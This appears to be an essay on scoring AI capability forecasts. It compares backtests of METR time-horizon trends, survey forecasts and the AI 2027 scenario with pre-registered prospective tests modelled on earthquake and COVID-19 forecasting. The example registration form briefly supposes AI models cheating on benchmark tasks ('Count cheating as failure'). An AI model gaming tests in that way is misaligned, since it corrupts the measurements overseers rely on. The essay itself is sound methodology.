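The survey's median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but less accurate about AI's effects beyond benchmarks. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion.

Old data caused part of this miss. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on an August 2024 figure, but revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which from the correct base gives about $22 billion. By that reckoning, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. A backtest run today would start from $6.4 billion and make the same forecasters look better than they were.

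Recorded outcomes can also change after a forecast is scored. Epoch AI first recorded the best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's error from about 6 points to 13.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median answers have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if not) of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's decisions are weak evidence about forecasting skill in general, but the result contrasts with the good results on benchmarks.

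The participants were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner predicted higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate as the others.

### METR's trend after March 2025

METR published its trend in March 2025, so every AI model released since then provides a real test of it. The trend's long-run doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, but Kwa and colleagues also thought growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling about every 3.5 months.

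The table extends both rates from the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

| Model | Released | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 3.5-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 2 h 52 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 24 min | 5 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
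| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 3 min | 9 h 21 min | about 12 h |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low every time, and by February 2026 they were too low by a factor of four. The trend predicted three hours, well below the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of the paper's interval, gives only four hours. The doubling-time interval covered uncertainty in the line fitted to past models, but not a change in the rate of progress.

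The comparison in the last row is slightly inexact because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. But the change raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%, and the old trend's prediction for that model was already too low by a factor of two on the old tasks.

The faster rate came within about 25% of every measurement. METR's later fit to models released since 2024, a doubling every 109 days, also does well and gives about nine hours for February 2026. But METR made that fit after seeing models released up to November 2025, so only the last row tests it.

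In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published both a long-run rate and a faster one from METR's data, but they trusted the long-run rate more, for sensible reasons. Anyone who now credits METR's method with an accurate forecast because of the faster rate is choosing between the two in hindsight.

The verdict would also have depended on when the forecasts were scored. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Six months later the measured horizon was 12 hours, so the 3.5-month rate that had looked too fast in August looked slightly too slow in February.

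### The update of November 2026

In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

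The 3.6-month figure comes from press coverage and may be wrong, since Faisal's article also gives the original doubling time as about four months, when it was seven. If it is right, growth has kept the pace that *METR Time Horizons* calculated for models released since 2024, and the slowdown that the post forecast for 2026 or 2027 has not yet begun.

Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original seven-month trend reaches a 40-hour week in April 2028, and the 3.5-month trend reaches it in September 2026. The reported result is well over a year ahead of the original trend and close to the faster one. This comparison is looser than the earlier ones, because the November update includes much longer tasks than the suite behind the 2025 forecasts, and "about a week" in a news story is not a measured 50% horizon.

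### A forecast that aged in three weeks

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra has a good forecasting record, having come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5. By early March, after METR had estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too low. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

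Both forecasts amount to a choice of growth rate. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives 35 hours at the end of December, while doubling every 3.6 months gives 96. The working week reported in November matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast and is less than half of the March guess. It is too early to say which forecast was closer, because the year has a few weeks left and the reported figure is rough.

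These forecasts may be impossible to score properly, because even the January median is above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements become unreliable. When METR added that warning to its time-horizon page in May 2026, it had published no horizon for several new models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Publishing only the figures it trusts is good practice, but the outcomes that are hardest to measure, and may also be the highest, can then be missing when someone scores a forecast.

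Adding more long tasks helps only to a degree. METR wrote in January that the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, weeks later, the ratio was 5.5.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will still make sense for much longer tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months consists largely of smaller jobs, which AI agents could divide among themselves. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would no longer be a good measure of its limits.

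### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published an assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, using data up to the end of 2025. It estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events that the scenario places 12 months apart would happen more than 18 months apart.

The scenario was published nearly two years before early 2027, when it has superhuman programmers arriving. Stretching that interval by the same proportion moves their arrival to early 2028, which is within the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 that a reader quotes from the grading post for full automation of coding. The scenario is a much riskier forecast than an extended benchmark trend, and the grading post deserves credit for putting a number on how far it missed.

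But grading also involves choices, and here the forecasters made them after seeing the outcomes. One prediction concerned how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The forecasters said in the comments that they had set the starting level too high because METR had not yet published a study that found AI slowed some developers down. By their account, AI's effect on productivity grew during 2025, but only to about the level they had assumed for the start of that year. The prediction scored badly when measured from their mistaken starting point, and they think the grade was arguably too harsh.

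Readers thought other grades were too generous. One pointed out that the leading company in the scenario uses a powerful model internally for months before the public gets anything similar, while the actual delay seemed to be about a month. A co-author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

The choice of starting point can greatly change a forecast's grade. In August 2025, a reader of tdo's post noted that *AI 2027*'s trend predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so progress had run at roughly half the predicted pace. If o3's 71.7% from December 2024 is the starting score, the pace falls to a quarter of what was predicted. The best score at the end of 2025, 80.9%, was still below the level predicted for August.

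The next grading will be harder to dispute, at least on time horizons. According to the February post, as quoted by another reader, progress at *AI 2027*'s speed would mean an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the group's older model and about a year under its newer one. These predictions differ by a factor of about 17, so even a rough measurement could distinguish them.

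### How much a few outcomes can settle

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. Cotra gave a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see outcomes fall outside such a range 40% of the time.

Exposing even a seriously overconfident method takes many outcomes. Suppose a method's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time. An analyst counts how many outcomes fall inside the intervals and rejects the method if a well-calibrated one would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low.

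| Independent outcomes | Hits at which the analyst rejects the method | Chance of catching the overconfident method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 or fewer | 19% |
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 62% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 87% |

AI forecasts provide far fewer than 20 independent outcomes. The survey covered five benchmarks, but the same few companies set the records on them in the same year. The formula and the survey also both missed on two of the three benchmarks they had in common. METR's four models in the table form one sequence, and their forecasts all start from the same point, so they mostly test a single claim about the growth rate in 2025.

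A single outcome can still refute a forecast that ruled it out. The hyperbola that predicted an infinite horizon in November 2025 failed that month, and the sigmoid with a ceiling of three to four hours failed as soon as METR measured a model well above it. The seven-month doubling time also failed for early 2026, because its forecast of three hours lies outside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But that interval contains the forecasts from every doubling time between about 57 and 142 days, including 3.5 months and 109 days, so we can't use this measurement to choose among them.

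## Designing tests whose specification is fixed in advance

This table lists ways to take hindsight out of a test, from weakest to strongest. Analysts can combine them.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Report every specification tried | Silent selection of the best result | Hindsight in the list of specifications |
| Let a written rule choose the specification at each forecast origin | Choosing among candidates with later data | Hindsight in the list of candidates and in the rule |
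| Use the data vintage of each origin | Later corrections and new tasks | Hindsight in the choice of series, candidates and rule |
| Publish a frozen forecast with its code and date | All hindsight about later outcomes | Arguments about scoring, unless the forecaster fixes that too |

### Reporting every specification

Each combination of the choices described in earlier sections gives its own answer. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, call the whole set of answers a multiverse. Researchers who do a multiverse analysis publish all the answers instead of a single result. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* explains one version, specification-curve analysis, in which researchers list every defensible choice and then display the results.

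Three start dates (2019, 2023 and 2024) and two task suites give six METR doubling times, ranging from 196 days down to 89. These correspond to growth of 3.6-fold to 17-fold a year, so readers learn little about how fast AI is improving from an article that quotes only one of them.

Publishing all six stops an analyst from reporting only a favorite and supplies the list of attempts that White's reality check requires. But the analyst still decides what goes on the list. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that analysts can "selectively add or omit pathways", and proposes collecting the choices from a crowd of researchers. This would reduce the effect of any one person's bias, but everyone in a crowd assembled in 2026 would know that scores jumped in late 2024.

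### Letting a written rule choose

An analyst can also write down a rule that picks the specification at each forecast origin, using only what had happened by then. A short series from METR's first task suite shows how this works. At the start of each June and January from mid-2023 to 2026, the longest horizons were 5.4, 8.5, 9.2, 39, 94 and 289 minutes. The analyst considers three ways to forecast the next value:

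- The long line is a straight line through the logarithms of all the values so far.
- The recent line passes through the logarithms of the latest two values only.
- The third forecast is no change.

The rule is to use the candidate with the smallest average miss up to that point. The analyst measures misses in doublings, so a forecast of half or twice the true value misses by 1. The first forecast only gives each candidate a track record.

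| Forecast origin | Value forecast | True value (minutes) | Long line | Recent line | No change | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | June 2024 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 8.5 | – |
| June 2024 | January 2025 | 39 | 13 | 10 | 9.2 | No change |
| January 2025 | June 2025 | 94 | 47 | 109 | 39 | Long line |
| June 2025 | January 2026 | 289 | 163 | 322 | 94 | Recent line |
| Average miss, last three forecasts | | | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.66 | 1.08 |

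In June 2024, "no change" had the best record because GPT-4o had barely improved on GPT-4, so the rule selected it just before the horizon quadrupled. The rule did not select the recent line until the last forecast.

An analyst who looks back over the whole table would pick the recent line and report an average miss of 0.77 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. The rule's average miss is 1.08 doublings, or a factor of 2.1. The rule's average is the fairer estimate of how well this analyst would have done, because it includes the misses made while finding out which method works.

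### The menu problem

The rule chooses from a list of candidates that the analyst wrote in 2026. The list includes "no change" because someone in mid-2024, after a year of little growth, would have wanted it there. An analyst who knows that growth resumed might leave it out as too silly. The two lines would then tie in June 2024, and if the analyst settled ties in favor of the long line, the rule's average miss would drop to 0.90. Both versions of the rule use only data available at the time of each forecast, but leaving out "no change" because growth later resumed brings hindsight into the test.

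Adding a separate line for reasoning models, which no menu written in 2023 could have included, would distort the backtest more. In this series the line first exists in June 2025, when it passes through o1 and o3 and is identical to the recent line. If the analyst scores it only where it exists, its average miss is 0.16, about a fifth of the recent line's, but only because it skips the hard forecasts.

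An analyst can limit the problem by taking the menu of candidate models from work published before the first forecast origin. The studies of technology costs described earlier appeared by 2016, so a backtest that starts in 2023 could fairly use their methods. The analyst could also register a general rule for adding candidates, but someone would still have to decide when a new kind of model has arrived.

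### Using the data of the time

Another flaw in the series above is that nobody could have had it in 2024. METR published its first horizons in March 2025, so METR data existed at only one of the four forecast origins in the table, June 2025. Limiting each forecast to data published by its origin would leave this backtest with one forecast.

This remedy is therefore more useful for future tests than for past ones. METR has put the results from its old and new task suites in a public repository, and an analyst can save a dated copy whenever the file changes. A few years of saved copies would allow a backtest that uses exactly the data a forecaster had at each forecast date.

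### Frozen forecasts in earthquake science

Only a forecast published before the outcomes exist keeps out all hindsight about them. Seismologists have built institutions around this idea, partly because their field has a long history of predictions that seemed to work and then failed. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, describe three kinds of test:

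- A retrospective test compares a model with past earthquakes that its makers may already know about.
- A pseudo-prospective test is the same as a backtest.
- A prospective test scores forecasts issued before the earthquakes happened.

The main organization for prospective tests is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began in California in 2007. By 2018 its four testing centers were together testing more than 400 models and model versions, according to Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. Participants first agree on the region, magnitude range, source of earthquake data and scoring method. Modelers must then specify their forecasts completely, "with zero degrees of freedom", and nobody may reinterpret the data afterwards.

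CSEP grew out of a contest to forecast earthquakes in California, for which researchers submitted their forecasts before January 1, 2006. The winner for 2006 to 2010 was HKJ, a model that assumes larger earthquakes will strike where many small ones have occurred. Other researchers then combined HKJ with its rivals and tuned the combinations on the 31 earthquakes from those five years. Several combinations beat HKJ on the same earthquakes, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

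*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) scored 16 of these combinations on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. The table shows three of the most promising, scored by information gain per earthquake over HKJ. A gain of 0.5 roughly means that the model gave the earthquakes that occurred 1.6 times the probability that HKJ did.

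| HKJ combined with a model of | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 (used for tuning) | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate movements and faults | 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Fluctuations in earthquake activity | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Ground deformation, southern California | 0.5 | −0.68 |

None of the 16 combinations was significantly better than HKJ on the later earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues think this may be mainly because 31 earthquakes were too few to tune the combinations reliably. They also mention that no large earthquakes struck the major known faults, which may have favored HKJ. A worldwide combination tuned on 1,085 earthquakes has continued to outperform its component models on 651 later ones. AI trends have only a dozen or two frontier models, a sample much closer in size to the 31 Californian earthquakes.

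The first few years of this test were pseudo-prospective, because the paper that introduced the combinations dates from 2014 and 8 of the 40 earthquakes happened before then.

The original models' results also show that one prospective test doesn't settle a ranking. The model based on fluctuations in activity trailed HKJ by 0.31 in the first period and 3.38 in the second, while a southern Californian model that smooths past earthquakes narrowed its deficit from 1.04 to 0.33.

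### Forecast hubs for COVID-19

Epidemiologists run prospective tests on a faster schedule. In a forecast hub, independent teams submit forecasts to a public repository every week, in a common format. For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues deposited their rules for scoring on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Thirteen teams then forecast cases and deaths for ten weeks. Bracher and colleagues insisted on real time because, they write, even when a retrospective study imitates the conditions of the day, "some benefit of hindsight remains".

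The hub also combined the teams' forecasts into ensembles. Earlier studies of influenza and dengue had found that ensembles performed best, and the hub's US counterpart had found the same for COVID-19. In Germany and Poland the ensemble did well, but some single models did as well or better. For German cases, the ensemble's error was 38% lower one week ahead than that of a forecast that repeated the most recent week's number, but only 2% lower two weeks ahead.

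The protocol also kept the researchers from presenting whichever version of the ensemble did best on each target. The hub built its ensemble in three ways and had chosen the median of the teams' forecasts in advance as the main one. The median had the smallest error of the three for German cases, but the largest for German deaths two weeks ahead, at 216 against 174 for the mean and 147 for an average weighted by recent performance.

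Bracher and colleagues met several surprises in their ten-week study. The European agency that supplied the data stopped publishing daily figures five days before the study ended, so the researchers switched to national sources that had agreed with it until then. Poland added 22,000 old cases to its record in a single day. The researchers had foreseen that some teams would miss a week, and gave any team that did so the worst score that another team received for that target, to keep teams from skipping difficult weeks. They had registered only one simple reference forecast, and disclosed that they added two more later.

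### A registration form for an AI trend

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form for fixing such details. Before fitting any model, the researcher states the question, the data, the measure of success and the reference forecasts. Before testing, the researcher describes the final model, reports any changes of plan and says whether they have already seen the test data. In a trial, six doctoral students used the form while building models to predict depression among teenagers. Three said that if the test result disappointed them, they would go back to the test data in ways that could have made the estimate unreliable.

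Anyone who backtests a well-known AI trend has already seen some of the data, so the form below covers only outcomes that don't exist yet. The example is a forecast of METR's time horizon, registered on December 15, 2026.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The longest 50% time horizon METR has published for a publicly released model |
| Series and version | METR's estimates in the version of November 2026, with a copy of the data and code deposited on the day of registration |
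| Data already seen | Every horizon published by December 15, 2026 |
| Inclusion rule | Models released in the previous 24 months that set a record at release. Remove no outliers. Count cheating as failure. |
| Curve | A least-squares straight line through the logarithms of the horizons |
| Forecast | 170 hours on June 30, 2027 and 540 hours on December 31, 2027 |
| 80% interval | A factor of three either way in June and five in December |
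| Reference forecast | The latest record, doubling every seven months: 84 hours and 152 hours |
| Error measure | The miss in doublings, averaged over both dates |
| Scoring dates | June 30 and December 31, 2027, using what METR has published 60 days later |
| If the benchmark saturates or the series ends | Treat the last reliable record as a lower bound. A forecast below it misses by the distance to the bound. Mark a forecast above it "not refuted". |
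| If METR revises the benchmark | Multiply both forecasts by the median change in the three newest models measured on both versions. Also report the score without this adjustment. |
| Other forecasts by the same author | None |
| Changes | A new idea needs a new form. Keep scoring the old forecast. |

The forecast starts from the press figures for METR's November update, a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A real forecaster would use the output of the deposited code instead.

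Comparing a method with a reference forecast shows whether the method adds anything. In earthquake science, Zhang and colleagues describe a neural network, published in *Nature*, that used 13,000 parameters to forecast where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers later matched its accuracy with a two-parameter formula. In the example, the reference forecast uses the doubling time METR published in 2025. It differs from the method's forecast by a factor of 2 in June and 3.5 in December. A single horizon estimate is reliable to within a factor of about two, so only the December result could separate the forecasts.

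The error measure should also be chosen in advance, because it can determine the result. Hofman and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting how often people re-post a message on social media. Predictions of whether a message would reach ten re-posts were nearly 100% accurate, since few messages do, but predictions of the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation.

Forecasts would already have needed the saturation clause in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected method. At METR's January doubling time of 131 days, the trend would pass 16 hours, the limit METR gives for reliable measurements, at the end of March. Nguyen and Fithian note that the plot ended with Claude Mythos in May. A forecaster who had registered a number for December without such a clause would have nothing to score it against. Treating the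 last record as a lower bound is better than cancelling the forecast, because the record can't fall. This approach favors high forecasts, though, so the forecaster should not count "not refuted" as a success.

The rule for revisions can also be checked against the past. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the three newest models it measured on both suites were Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon rose by 11%, GPT-5 (55%) and Claude Opus 4 (18%). The rule would have raised an existing forecast by 18%. That adjustment is crude, given how much the three figures differ, but the rule prevents the forecaster from choosing a more convenient one later.

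The entry on other forecasts guards against a version of White's newsletter swindle, in which someone registers 20 forecasts and later advertises only the one that came true. The entry works only if the forms are public.

Many forecasts are too vague to register. *METR Time Horizons*, for instance, forecast that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Registering that forecast would have required stating how slow growth would be, by what date, and on which version of METR's tasks.

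### Are prospective tests too slow?

Rival forecasts diverge sooner when a field changes quickly. This weakens the most common objection to prospective tests, which is that AI changes within months, so the results may arrive too late to be useful. A trend that doubles every 3.6 months gets ahead of one that doubles every seven months by a factor of two in about seven months. The Californian earthquake contest, by comparison, ran for five years. Forecasters can also register a new forecast every month, as the COVID-19 teams did every week, although overlapping forecasts don't count as independent tests.

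Some questions will take years to answer even if tests are registered in advance. The exponential and superexponential curves compared earlier, which had the same starting point and first doubling time, were only 2% apart after six months. People who must decide now about data centers or regulation will have to use backtests in the meantime.

Researchers can shorten the wait for results by testing methods that others have already published. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed prospective testing, in which the modeler isolates the model from everything that happened after the forecast date. An analyst today could run the unchanged code from an early 2025 AI forecast and score it on nearly two years of results. The analyst would have to score every method published around that time, since picking only the ones remembered as successful would reintroduce hindsight.

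### Can a frozen forecast learn?

Another objection is that a forecast fixed in December 2026 ignores everything learned in 2027. CSEP avoids this by fixing the program in advance instead of its output. Its testing centers install models from registered source code and run them automatically as new earthquake data arrive. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that update over time, tested from 2007 to 2018. In the example form, the deposited code could refit the line every three months and issue a new forecast without any decisions by the author.

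A program can't respond to a change that its author did not anticipate. People can, and in the COVID-19 study a forecast built from the predictions of experts and laypeople was often among the best, especially just after trends changed. Forecasters who want to use judgment can register new forecasts at any time, but the record then measures their skill, including their revisions, rather than whether the original curve works. Bracher and colleagues suspect that teams' continual revisions of their models were one reason weighting teams by past accuracy brought no clear benefit.

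### What a contaminated backtest can still catch

Defenders of backtests argue that hindsight usually makes a method look better than it is, so a method that fails even with hindsight is probably bad. Seismologists use retrospective tests this way. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested submitted forecasts against past Italian earthquakes to find those that consistently fail. In the METR series above, "no change" did worst over the three scored forecasts, and no reasonable choice of start date or data version would change that.

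A poor backtest score is strong evidence against a method only when the failure is large. Revised data can make a good method look worse than it was, as METR's new tasks did for a forecast of Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst can also use hindsight to make a rival's method look bad, by starting the test just before the one jump it missed. A poor score in one period can also overstate how far behind a model is, as shown by the Californian model that cut its deficit from 1.04 to 0.33. A backtest is still a reasonable way to drop methods that fail badly before registering the others.
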